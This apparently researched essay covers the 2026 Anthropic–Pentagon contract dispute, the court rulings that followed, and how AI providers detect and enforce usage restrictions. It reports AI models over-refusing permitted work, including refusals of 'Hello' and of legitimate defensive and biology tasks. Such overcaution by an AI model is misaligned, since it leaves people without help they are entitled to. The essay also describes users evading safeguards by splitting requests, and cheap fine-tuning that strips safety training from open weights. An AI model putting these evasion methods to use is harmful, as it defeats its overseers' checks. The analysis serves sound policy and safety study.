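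On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the Pentagon's demand general policy. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. Such a clause lets the customer use a model for any lawful purpose, even one the provider's usage policy prohibits.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was meanwhile exchanging draft contract language with Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering. On 24 February Amodei met Hegseth, who called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable". But he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If the company refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude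 without the restrictions.

A day before the deadline, Amodei refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

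The formal designations followed on 3 March, and the department gave its units 180 days to remove Claude. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The government later gave up much of Hegseth's announcement, conceding in court that no statute allowed him to ban all commercial dealings with Anthropic. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* lists other assurances from government lawyers about one of the two designations. They said contractors could still use Claude for work outside the department, and under a general licence could even use it to write software for a military system, unless the department told them not to on some other authority.

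### The case for leaving it to the government

Voters can remove a president who misuses AI, Congress can outlaw the misuse, and courts can enforce that law. Nobody elected Anthropic, and a company's staff write its usage policy and can change it without asking voters, Congress or the courts. If each supplier had its own policy, an officer who used five companies' models to plan one operation would have to follow five private sets of rules. Amodei accepted part of this argument, writing that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

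The Pentagon also had a practical worry that would remain even if everyone agreed with Anthropic's values. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of AI that the military depends on. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to Trump, and filed a brief supporting the government.

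The Pentagon cited two incidents. In one, Michael said, Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two restrictions. If that is accurate, the objection is serious, because a commander with drones approaching his base can't wait for the company to answer the phone. However, the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the usage policy.

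The second incident concerned the military operation of 3 January that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that, according to media accounts in the court record, an Anthropic executive had questioned the software contractor Palantir about the use of Claude and raised concerns about the operation. Michael wrote that this created doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before the designations that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation. The record does not show whether the executive was asking about the law, the morality of the operation or Claude's ability to do the job.

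These are good reasons for the Pentagon not to buy a model with conditions attached, but weaker reasons to blacklist the seller, because Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The government replied in court that Claude could still reach military systems through a subcontractor. This is a real problem with software that other companies build into their products, but Michael's memorandum justifying the designation did not mention it.

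### Anthropic's two reasons

Anthropic defended its two restrictions with different arguments. For surveillance, it argued that the law lags behind the technology. Amodei noted that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless by itself, but AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and for the whole population. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the Pentagon could use Claude for any of this that is legal.

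A limit based on each file's sensitivity would do little to prevent this, because much of the material is commercial data that anyone can buy. The Justice Department's rule on bulk data restricts the sale of Americans' location records to foreign adversaries, but not to the American government. Anthropic's restriction depended on what the analyst was doing with the records, so it covered purchased data too.

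Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved, mainly because he considered current AI models too unreliable for them. He supported the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine and thought that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department to improve reliability, and that the department had not accepted.

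A supplier is well placed to make this second argument because it has seen its model fail in ways a customer may not have. But Amodei gave no error rates in his statement, and the Pentagon could run its own tests. And if a later model makes fewer mistakes than a trained soldier in realistic trials, unreliability is no longer a reason to prohibit its use.

The argument about surveillance gets stronger as models improve, because a better model can be used to watch more people. It is also more political. Anthropic has no special expertise in how much privacy Americans should have, and the obvious remedy for an outdated law is for Congress to change it. Still, a company can decline to sell its product for a use without proving that the use is illegal. It is harder to say what the government may do to a company that declines.

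### What Anthropic could see and control

Anthropic's restrictions existed only in the contract, as the California court found, because of how the military version, Claude Gov, was set up.

Anthropic's commercial models have three layers of protection: training that shapes the model's behavior, safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and a usage policy that customers must accept. In Claude Gov, the safeguards were very limited. A monitor gave each prompt a risk score but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not read the scores or the prompts.

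Anthropic handed the model over to the department or one of its main contractors, and after that could not access it, alter it or shut it down. The model could not change by itself, so updating it meant training a new model to replace it. Cloud companies and the department tested each replacement before approving it, and the department decided when to deploy it. MLex's *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* reports that Anthropic told the appeals court much the same.

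Anthropic's inability to reach its model helped it in court, because it meant the company could not sabotage the model during a battle. It also made the restrictions hard to enforce. If a military unit had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would have found out only if somebody told it. The restrictions could still have had some effect, because a careful government lawyer would hesitate to approve a use that the contract forbade. But they would have done little to stop a unit willing to hide what it was doing.

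By the summer the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models. It argued instead that the company could secretly change a model's behaviour in advance, through training. The California court was unconvinced, because the government had not shown why its own tests would miss such a change and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The court found that the department's stated distrust of the company was the only remaining part of the argument specific to Anthropic.

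The appeals court in Washington gave much more weight to the influence of training. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. One incident the government cited, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the commercial model rather than Claude Gov. Anthropic said it had no remote kill switch. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority answered that training shapes each new version of Claude, and that the department cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber".

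Both courts have a point, because they were considering different periods. Anthropic had no control over an operation already under way, but it would have a lot of influence over the model the Pentagon might use next year. The Pentagon can refuse a new version, but only by keeping an old one while its enemies' models improve. However, every AI company trains its models, so the majority's argument explains why the Pentagon might worry about suppliers in general, but not why it should exclude only Anthropic.

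### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that two courts heard the dispute because Hegseth had used two statutes. The statutes sound alike but define a supply chain risk differently.

| | Designation before the California court | Designation before the D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
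| Who could pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Commit sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Commit sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government by 2-1, 25 September 2026 |

The early rulings had the same outcomes as the final ones. The California court blocked the government's measures on 26 March, and the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the designation it was reviewing. MeriTalk quotes the appeals judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the department obtains AI during a war.

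In its August judgment, the California court held that the first statute targets covert acts such as hacking, not open insistence on a contract term. It also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without the Pentagon calling them a security risk, and the threat of a designation came only after the dispute became public. Even after the designations, the government was discussing how agencies might use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, which would be odd if it suspected the company of sabotage.

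The D.C. Circuit majority read the second statute much more broadly. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. Neither definition requires a bad motive, so a company that openly limits what its product will do can be a supply chain risk even if its reasons are good.

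On free speech, the majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety. But it found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting regulation. It also held that Anthropic had a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion afterwards.

The D.C. Circuit majority was also more lenient about alternatives. Both statutes allow an exclusion only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The California court found no sign that the Pentagon had seriously considered any, but the D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could make what it called "a clean break" instead of investigating every possible use of Claude by each main contractor. Such an investigation would have been slow and expensive, a common difficulty with limits based on purpose.

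Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should mean something hostile and deceptive because it appears in a list with sabotage and malicious functions. On her reading, the law does not cover a contractor that honestly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, which supported Anthropic in the case and has members that sell to the government, shares this concern.

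Henderson's warning seems right about the incentives. The majority's reading leaves no obvious difference between a supplier that might secretly disable a weapon and one that states in its contract what it will not sell. To deal with the second supplier, the Pentagon would normally only need to stop buying from it.

The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with how the California court read the narrower statute. Neither ruling requires the Pentagon to buy a model with restrictions, and the California court explicitly said the department may choose its own AI supplier. The "any lawful use" policy of 9 January can therefore continue whichever side finally wins.

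On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November, and the designation remains in force. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, but the split decision gives the other judges an obvious reason to reconsider the case.

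### What the law requires of autonomous weapons

An "any lawful use" clause restricts only what the law already forbids. The law of armed conflict applies to every weapon and requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians. Beyond that, the main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, which the department last reissued in January 2023.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It does not ban such weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might exercise that judgment by deciding where and when to release a group of drones, without approving each strike.

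The directive also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. Exemptions include some human-supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent.

These are substantial controls, and a supplier that knows little about weapons might reasonably prefer them to its own. But the Pentagon wrote them and can change them without asking Congress, so a supplier that accepts "any lawful use" for autonomous weapons is largely relying on its customer to restrict itself.

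### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI says it has the same two red lines as Anthropic, plus a third against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. Yet it accepted the Pentagon's demand. The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) first allows the department to use the company's system "for all lawful purposes", then adds conditions. How far those conditions limit the department depends largely on how they refer to existing law.

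The condition on weapons is that the system will not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI's red line has no such qualification. Since Directive 3000.09 calls for appropriate human judgment but does not always require a person to approve a strike, the department could argue that for many weapons no policy requires human control. If so, the clause would not restrict the system's use with those weapons. The condition on high-stakes decisions also covers only decisions that already require human approval.

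OpenAI says the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they exist today, so its protections would survive if the government later loosened those rules. But the language OpenAI published gives a version date only for the directive, not for "Department policy". If the Pentagon rewrote the directive, the two sides could disagree about which version applied, and OpenAI would have to win that argument with a very powerful customer.

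The first version of the surveillance condition was also weak. It prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, so it might have allowed monitoring with a few constraints, and it did not mention data the government buys. On 2 March, after further talks with the department, OpenAI announced additional language prohibiting anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The language also records the department's understanding that this prohibits deliberate tracking, including with commercially acquired personal data.

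The new language directly addresses Amodei's example of purchased records. It is broader than Anthropic's restriction in one respect, because it covers domestic surveillance in general, not only mass surveillance. It also combines limits on purpose and data, since it forbids a purpose and specifies that the ban still applies when a certain type of data is used.

The word "intentionally" is the main weakness. Suppose an analyst is looking for a foreign spy and asks the system to examine purchased location records for every phone that passed an embassy last month. Most of the phones belong to Americans, and the system works out where their owners live and whom they meet. The department could say it intended to find one foreigner and the rest was incidental. Amodei had warned during the negotiations that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

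OpenAI almost had to refer to intent, because otherwise an American's name in an intercepted foreign email might put the department in breach. A better clause would also limit what the department may do with information it accidentally collects about Americans, for example by requiring it to delete the results for everyone except the suspected spy.

OpenAI says the department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use the services without a new agreement. This limit is easier to check than users' intentions, because a provider can usually tell which organisation an account belongs to.

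OpenAI relies on technical controls as well as wording. It runs the model only in the cloud and does not supply copies for "edge devices" such as drones. It keeps control of its safety systems, including classifiers that look for forbidden uses, and has staff with security clearances working with the government. OpenAI argues that these measures make its red lines more enforceable than those of companies that rely mainly on usage policies. The California court's findings about Claude Gov support the comparison, since Anthropic could not read the risk scores.

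Cloud-only deployment makes some weapons impractical. A drone whose radio link is jammed cannot reach a model in a distant data centre, so it can't use OpenAI's model to choose targets by itself. But OpenAI's claim that fully autonomous weapons would require a model on the device is too broad. A model in a data centre could pick a target from satellite images and send its coordinates to a missile battery with a good connection. The whole system would then select and attack targets without a human, even though no weapon contained the model.

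The classifiers could reveal such a use, but what OpenAI could do next is less clear. If the department's policy allowed the strike, the department would call it a lawful purpose under the contract. OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if the government violated the terms, but a use might cross OpenAI's red lines without violating those terms. In an internal memo that the press later published, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater", but he was writing about a rival, hours after the Pentagon had said it would cut ties with his own company, Anthropic. Live monitoring is also a real advantage over what Anthropic had.

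That advantage creates a legal risk for OpenAI. Under the D.C. Circuit majority's reading, a supplier may be a supply chain risk if it can control how its product works and deny the government some function, whatever its motives. OpenAI updates its classifiers while the military is using the system, so it has more immediate control than Anthropic ever had over Claude Gov. The Pentagon accepted this control from OpenAI but later called a weaker form of it a danger in Anthropic's case. The most obvious difference between the two cases is that OpenAI signed the "all lawful purposes" clause. OpenAI told the government that it opposed designating Anthropic a supply chain risk.

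### Congress and the civilian agencies

Legislation would answer the strongest objection to Anthropic's restrictions, because elected lawmakers would set the limit. It would also bind the Pentagon whichever company's model it used, so a supplier could not win contracts from a more restrictive competitor by allowing uses the law prohibited. A Senate committee has drafted rules on military AI for the annual defence bill, but they will bind nobody unless Congress enacts them.

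An "any lawful use" clause is little comfort to Anthropic now, but it would help such a law to work. Because the clause permits only lawful uses, if Congress prohibited the use of AI to track Americans through purchased data, every contract with the clause would exclude that use without further negotiation.

The government has been less consistent about the clause outside the military. The General Services Administration, which arranges purchasing for civilian agencies, included "any lawful" purpose in a draft contract clause in March 2026 but had dropped the phrase by June. Whether suppliers can restrict what agencies do with their models still depends on the rest of each contract, but a supplier that wants to forbid a civilian agency to use its model for mass surveillance would not have to agree to a term allowing any lawful use.

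## Whether a provider can tell what its model is used for

A supplier that forbids mass surveillance still has to find out whether a customer is doing it. Knowing about a forbidden use is separate from being able to stop it. A provider that hosts its own model can close an account in minutes but may not know that it should, while a company that has handed over copies of its model may learn of an abuse from news reports and be unable to do anything. On the Pentagon's networks, Anthropic could neither see how people used Claude nor switch it off. Even a provider that can read every request may not know the purpose, because a request shows only one step of somebody's plan.

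### Purpose as part of a plan

Computer scientists faced this problem before chatbots were common, because hospitals had to check that staff used patients' records only for permitted purposes such as treatment. *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) proposed a definition that a program could apply. Under this definition, an action is for a purpose if the person chose it as part of a plan for achieving that purpose. Earlier software relied on someone to label each action with its purpose, which left deciding what the action was for to intuition.

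*On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011), a technical report, describes a hospital doctor who also owns a private practice. The practice has a new technique for finding bone damage in X-rays. The doctor X-rays a patient at the hospital and sends the record to his own practice for analysis. He says he needed the analysis for a diagnosis, which would make it treatment, but the hospital's auditor suspects that he wanted the fee.

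The auditor can judge whether the doctor sent the record for treatment by asking, as Tschantz and colleagues do, whether that step was redundant. This means removing it, leaving the other steps unchanged, and checking whether the plan still reaches its goal. If the X-ray plainly showed a fracture, the doctor could have made the diagnosis without the specialist, so sending the record was not for treatment. Asking whether the step was necessary would be too strict. If either of two specialists could have made the diagnosis, the doctor didn't need the one he chose, but sending her the record was still for treatment. A step can also be for a purpose without achieving it, since a sensible test sometimes finds nothing.

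They make this precise with a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of choices with uncertain results. It includes the situations a person can be in, the actions available, the probability that each action leads to each new situation, and a score for how well each action serves the purpose. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less. Someone acting only for that purpose picks a plan with the highest expected total score and skips any step that adds nothing to it.

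In the example, the X-ray is clear enough for a diagnosis 90% of the time. Otherwise the doctor must send it to his practice, whose test succeeds 80% of the time. A diagnosis scores 12. When the X-ray is clear, diagnosing at once is worth 12γ, while sending it to the practice first is worth 12γ² because the diagnosis comes one step later. If γ is 0.9, these values are 10.8 and 9.72, so a doctor planning only for treatment would never send a clear X-ray to his practice.

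### What a log can prove

Suppose a hospital allows doctors to send records out only for treatment, and an auditor reads the log. If it shows a clear X-ray followed by a referral and then a diagnosis, the doctor broke the rule, because no best plan for treatment includes that referral. If the X-ray was unclear, the log is consistent with treatment but doesn't prove he obeyed the rule, because a doctor who cared only about the referral fee would have sent the X-ray too. Tschantz and colleagues think compliance is practically impossible to prove, but this doesn't trouble them much, since a doctor with the wrong motive has at least done what a good doctor would do.

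A longer log makes it easier for a provider to tell what its model is used for. In this model, an honest doctor with 100 patients refers about 10 of them, while one who only wants fees refers all 100. The greedy doctor can avoid detection by referring only the unclear cases, but then his patients get the right treatment.

The logic reverses when a rule forbids a purpose, as usage policies often do. If a log fits no plan for the forbidden purpose, the user has complied. If it does fit one, that doesn't prove a violation, because the same actions may also fit an innocent plan. A provider can be confident that a customer who only asks for recipes isn't using the model for mass surveillance, but it can't conclude that a customer who asks for summaries of location data is. Tschantz and colleagues suggest that auditors concentrate on logs that fit the forbidden purpose and no permitted one.

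Purpose is easier to judge in a hospital than in a chatbot. Even so, an auditor judging why a doctor referred an X-ray has to know whether the X-ray was clear and what else the doctor could have done. She also has to assume that he plans well, because a tired doctor who refers a clear X-ray by mistake leaves the same log as a greedy doctor who does it on purpose. Software for checking logs tends not to cover these judgments. In *Privacy through Accountability*, an algorithm checks conditions about timing automatically but leaves conditions about purposes or beliefs for people to check by other means. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) notes that such systems usually treat a purpose as just a label, and proposes checking that the user could achieve the stated purpose.

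### What reaches the provider

A provider that hosts its model has plenty of information about how the model is used. Depending on the contract, it may be able to read the prompts, uploaded files and model's answers. It may also see tool calls, which are the commands a model sends to other software, such as a web search. It has the account's details, some idea of where the user is connecting from, and whatever the user has said about their job. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* also lists public information and tips from intelligence partners as sources.

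A provider's log ends with the model's answer, so the provider usually doesn't see the decision that follows, whereas the hospital's log also recorded the diagnosis. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in Yemen that used Claude to write rocket guidance software. Anthropic had only a limited view of the wider weapons programme, but it learned of an apparently failed test launch when the group came back to Claude within hours to work out what had gone wrong.

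A user's stated role is weak evidence because anyone can claim any role. In the same report, Anthropic assessed that a user who claimed to be a manufacturer in the US defence sector was associated with a Chinese one. A buyer in Russia said that a customer wanted German magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields, for civilian biomedical work. Anthropic thought the buyer's operation probably served the Russian government and defence industry, but it couldn't confirm the final customer for every order.

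Anthropic published these cases because they were notable. They show that a provider can sometimes work out what a customer is doing, but not how often it fails.

### One request with three purposes

Suppose someone uploads a month of one woman's location records and asks the model to summarise where she went each day and point out any habits. A detective with a warrant might ask this about a suspect. A daughter might ask it about her mother, who has dementia and agreed to carry a tracker in case she got lost. A man might ask it about his former wife, who moved away to escape him. The model can give all three the same kind of summary. If the man then waits outside his former wife's gym on a Tuesday evening, the provider will not see it.

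Context sometimes helps. The man may have complained about his divorce earlier in the conversation, or the file may come from an app for secretly tracking phones. But he can leave out the divorce, rename the file, and say he is worried about his mother if the model asks why he wants the summary. The purpose can also change later, for example if one of the detective's colleagues has a grudge against the suspect and finds the summary. In Tschantz and colleagues' terms, the request fits a good plan for each of the three purposes, and the log contains nothing like the clear X-ray that would rule one out.

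*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends judging a request by its technical content instead of trying to establish its purpose, since two users with different purposes may ask for identical actions and attackers may hide their intentions. The provider would estimate how much the answer contributes to an attack, how risky that attack is, how much the answer helps defenders, how often legitimate users ask for such things, and how complex the task is.

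Restricting certain kinds of content, whatever the user's purpose, is workable, but it treats a detective and a stalker alike. It replaces the purpose-based limit with something closer to a data-based one, which also tends to block harmless uses.

### Why most alarms are false

A provider may rely on a misuse classifier, a program that scores requests or answers for signs of forbidden use. When legitimate requests far outnumber forbidden ones, even an accurate classifier can flag mostly legitimate requests. Suppose 1,000 out of a million requests serve a forbidden purpose, and the classifier catches 95% of these but also flags 1% of the legitimate requests. It classifies about 99% of all requests correctly. But it flags 950 forbidden requests and 9,990 legitimate ones, so only about 9% of the requests it flags are forbidden.

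The result depends much more on some of these numbers than on others:

| Change to the example | Requests flagged | Share really forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,940 | 9% |
| The classifier catches every forbidden request | 10,990 | 9% |
| False alarms fall to 0.1% | 1,949 | 49% |
| False alarms rise to 5% | 50,900 | 2% |
| Only 0.01% of requests are forbidden | 10,094 | 1% |

Catching the last 50 forbidden requests hardly changes the share, because there are so few of them. Reducing false alarms changes it a lot.

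A second classifier can also help. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 90% of the requests flagged by both would actually be forbidden. But two programs that read the same words will tend to make the same mistakes, and neither can identify the stalker if his request looks just like the daughter's. Human reviewers couldn't tell those requests apart either, and at five minutes each, the 10,940 flagged requests would take them more than 900 hours.

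Popular chatbots also receive far more than a million requests. OpenAI says 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week. If each of them asked only one question a week, a classifier with these error rates would flag about 2.5 million of those questions.

Outsiders often don't know the error rates. According to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused messages like "Hello". Anthropic did not immediately say how often the model refused requests, so it was unclear whether the false-alarm rate was above or below 5%.

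### Tests on hard cases

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models judge requests that look dangerous, where mistakes are most likely. It used 2,390 prompts from an American competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. Every prompt came from a defender, so every refusal counted as a mistake.

The three models tested refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. Meta's Llama 3.3 refused 6.6% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%. The models refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. They refused 43.8% of requests for help making a system harder to attack, but none of the requests to analyse logs. These figures count vague or evasive answers as well as outright refusals. The models date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of how often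 current models refuse.

The models refused students more often when the students said they had permission. They refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned being on the defending team or taking part in an authorised competition, and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed those statements, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. The overall rates imply that only about 6% of the prompts mentioned permission, so this result is based on a fairly small group.

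Campbell and colleagues think this shows that the models fail to take authorisation seriously. But the models had no way to check whether users were authorised, and attackers also claim to be. Whether the claim should count for or against a user depends on whether honest or dishonest people make it more often, and no one can measure that with a dataset that contains no attackers. Campbell and colleagues also note that real security teams have explicit, auditable records of who may do what. A provider that could consult those records would learn far more than it can from a claim in the prompt.

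*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests for both kinds of mistake in biology. Fourteen experts wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. One routine task, designing molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, resembles work on antivenom. The hazardous tasks use blander language, and a model can recognise the danger only by analysing the attached data. The researchers ran each task three times on each of 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent.

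Nearly all of the 16 combinations refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones, whereas a good judge would refuse most of the hazardous tasks and few of the routine ones. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% for routine tasks and from 1% to 62% for hazardous ones. Combinations that refused many tasks of one kind also refused many of the other, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the systems were mostly reacting to the wording. Most refusals came from filters that block a request before the model processes it. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, and the model itself declined only 4%.

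When the models were asked to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of doing it, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13% before. This small improvement is based on few cases because the filters had blocked so many of the others.

These rates don't belong in the table of false alarms, because the experts wrote the routine tasks to resemble dangerous ones, and most people never ask a chatbot about subjects like cobra toxin. Wintermute and colleagues also accept that a cautious provider might reasonably refuse some of the routine tasks. The benchmark is still a bad sign for anyone hoping to detect purpose, because a hazardous data file contains the hazard, but the stalker's file may not show the stalker's intentions. *BioTIER* (2026), another biology benchmark, describes a similar problem with existing safeguards, many of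 which either refuse broad areas of the subject or allow too much.

### The CDC's refused prompts

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ran into such refusals in 2025 on some of its prompts to the ordinary commercial version of Claude. The US District Court for the Northern District of California described the episode in its ruling on the Pentagon dispute but did not say what the prompts were about. The most likely explanation is that the CDC asked about dangerous diseases and the topic triggered the safeguards. The CDC's ordinary work may involve questions that would be worrying from an anonymous stranger.

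Anthropic then worked with the government and other companies to make the model usable in a way that suited the agency's mission and expertise, so it helped to know who was asking. The court found no sign that the CDC thought Anthropic had imposed the limits maliciously or carelessly, or was unhappy with the solution.

Knowing who the customer is helps a provider judge how many of a classifier's alarms are false. If only one in 100,000 of the CDC's requests served a forbidden purpose, the classifier in the earlier example would be right about roughly one flagged request in 1,000, and the provider could sensibly ignore most of its alarms. But the provider would be judging the agency's staff as a group. It couldn't tell what any particular employee wants, and a dishonest one would benefit from everyone else's good reputation.

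### When investigators read the whole account

A provider's investigators can identify a user's purpose better than a classifier can because they can read months of conversations and compare them with other evidence. Some users also make their purpose obvious. In one Iranian operation that Anthropic describes, Claude refused nine out of ten direct requests that were openly malicious. Splitting work across requests or accounts hides its purpose, and Anthropic found that its safeguards worked less consistently when users did this.

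Purpose is harder to judge in biology, because the same experiment can help to develop a vaccine or a weapon. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have changed how chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spreads and evades the immune system. The researchers appeared from the application to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute, and this combination led Anthropic to investigate further.

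In another case, Claude drafted a whole application for research on how the family of viruses that includes smallpox disables the immune system. The classifiers allowed it because the application focused on weakening a virus. Anthropic acknowledges that the findings would be equally useful to someone who wanted to keep a virus dangerous.

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company could not tell whether the research was legitimate, and it erred on the side of caution because missing a real threat could have severe consequences. Such caution is reasonable when the danger is a pandemic, since even an alarm that is right 9% of the time may be worth acting on, but it would be a bad way to treat recruiters who might be ranking CVs.

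Sometimes even the user doesn't know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme that employed thousands of researchers. Most of them mistakenly believed they were doing basic or defensive research, and would have said so if asked.

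## What providers can enforce, from hosted services to open weights

A provider's control over forbidden uses depends mainly on whose computers run the model. Control is greatest when the provider hosts the model itself, and least when it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download.

### Five ways to supply a model

Suppose a provider requires a qualified person to review every insurance claim that its model recommends denying, and an insurer skips the review. If the provider hosts the model, it can read the letters the insurer sends and the recommendations the model returns, and it can cut off the insurer's access the same day. But it can't see whether anyone reviewed a recommendation before the insurer denied the claim, so it would need the insurer's records to prove the breach.

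Providers agree with some business customers to delete each request once the model has answered it. A classifier can still scan and block requests as they arrive, but investigators can't read them later. On Google Cloud's Vertex AI service in 2025, staff could read prompts that software had flagged and ask the customer about them, but customers could apply to opt out of having their prompts logged, and those who paid by invoice were exempt. Invoiced customers are probably larger on average, so Google may have been least able to review prompts from the organisations that make the most decisions about other people.

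A provider can also sell its model through another company's cloud. The provider's usage policy may still bind the customer, but the cloud company runs the service and may hold the only logs. Google's prompt logging covered only Google's own models, so it would not have recorded an insurer misusing another company's model on Vertex AI.

A provider may see nothing of how its model is used on an isolated network, such as the one where the Pentagon ran Claude. If the weights are downloadable, the provider may not even know who has the model.

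| Arrangement | What the provider can see | What it can block | What it can revoke | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own hosted service | Requests, files, answers and account details | Requests and answers | The account | What the customer asked, but not what it did with the answer |
| Hosted service with no data retention | Each request while the model is answering it | Requests and answers | The account | Little, unless it keeps a record of blocks or classifier scores |
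| A partner's cloud | Whatever the partner passes on | Whatever the model refuses or the partner agrees to filter | Access, with the partner's help | What the partner's logs show, if the partner shares them |
| An isolated customer network | Nothing, unless the customer reports it | Only what the model itself refuses | Future versions and support | What the customer or a whistleblower discloses |
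| Downloadable weights | Only public evidence | What the model refuses, until someone retrains it | The licence, but not the copy | What users publish or leak |

Refusals that a provider trains into a model work wherever the model runs, even on an isolated network. But people can remove them cheaply from downloaded weights. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish spent less than $200 retraining what was then Meta's largest open model, and cut its refusal rate for harmful requests to about 1%.

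### What the usage policies require

The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* that took effect on 12 November 2026 lists 11 areas in which a recommendation about a particular person counts as high-risk. A qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must review it before anyone acts on it or gives it as advice to someone who might rely on it. The person concerned must also be told that AI produced it.

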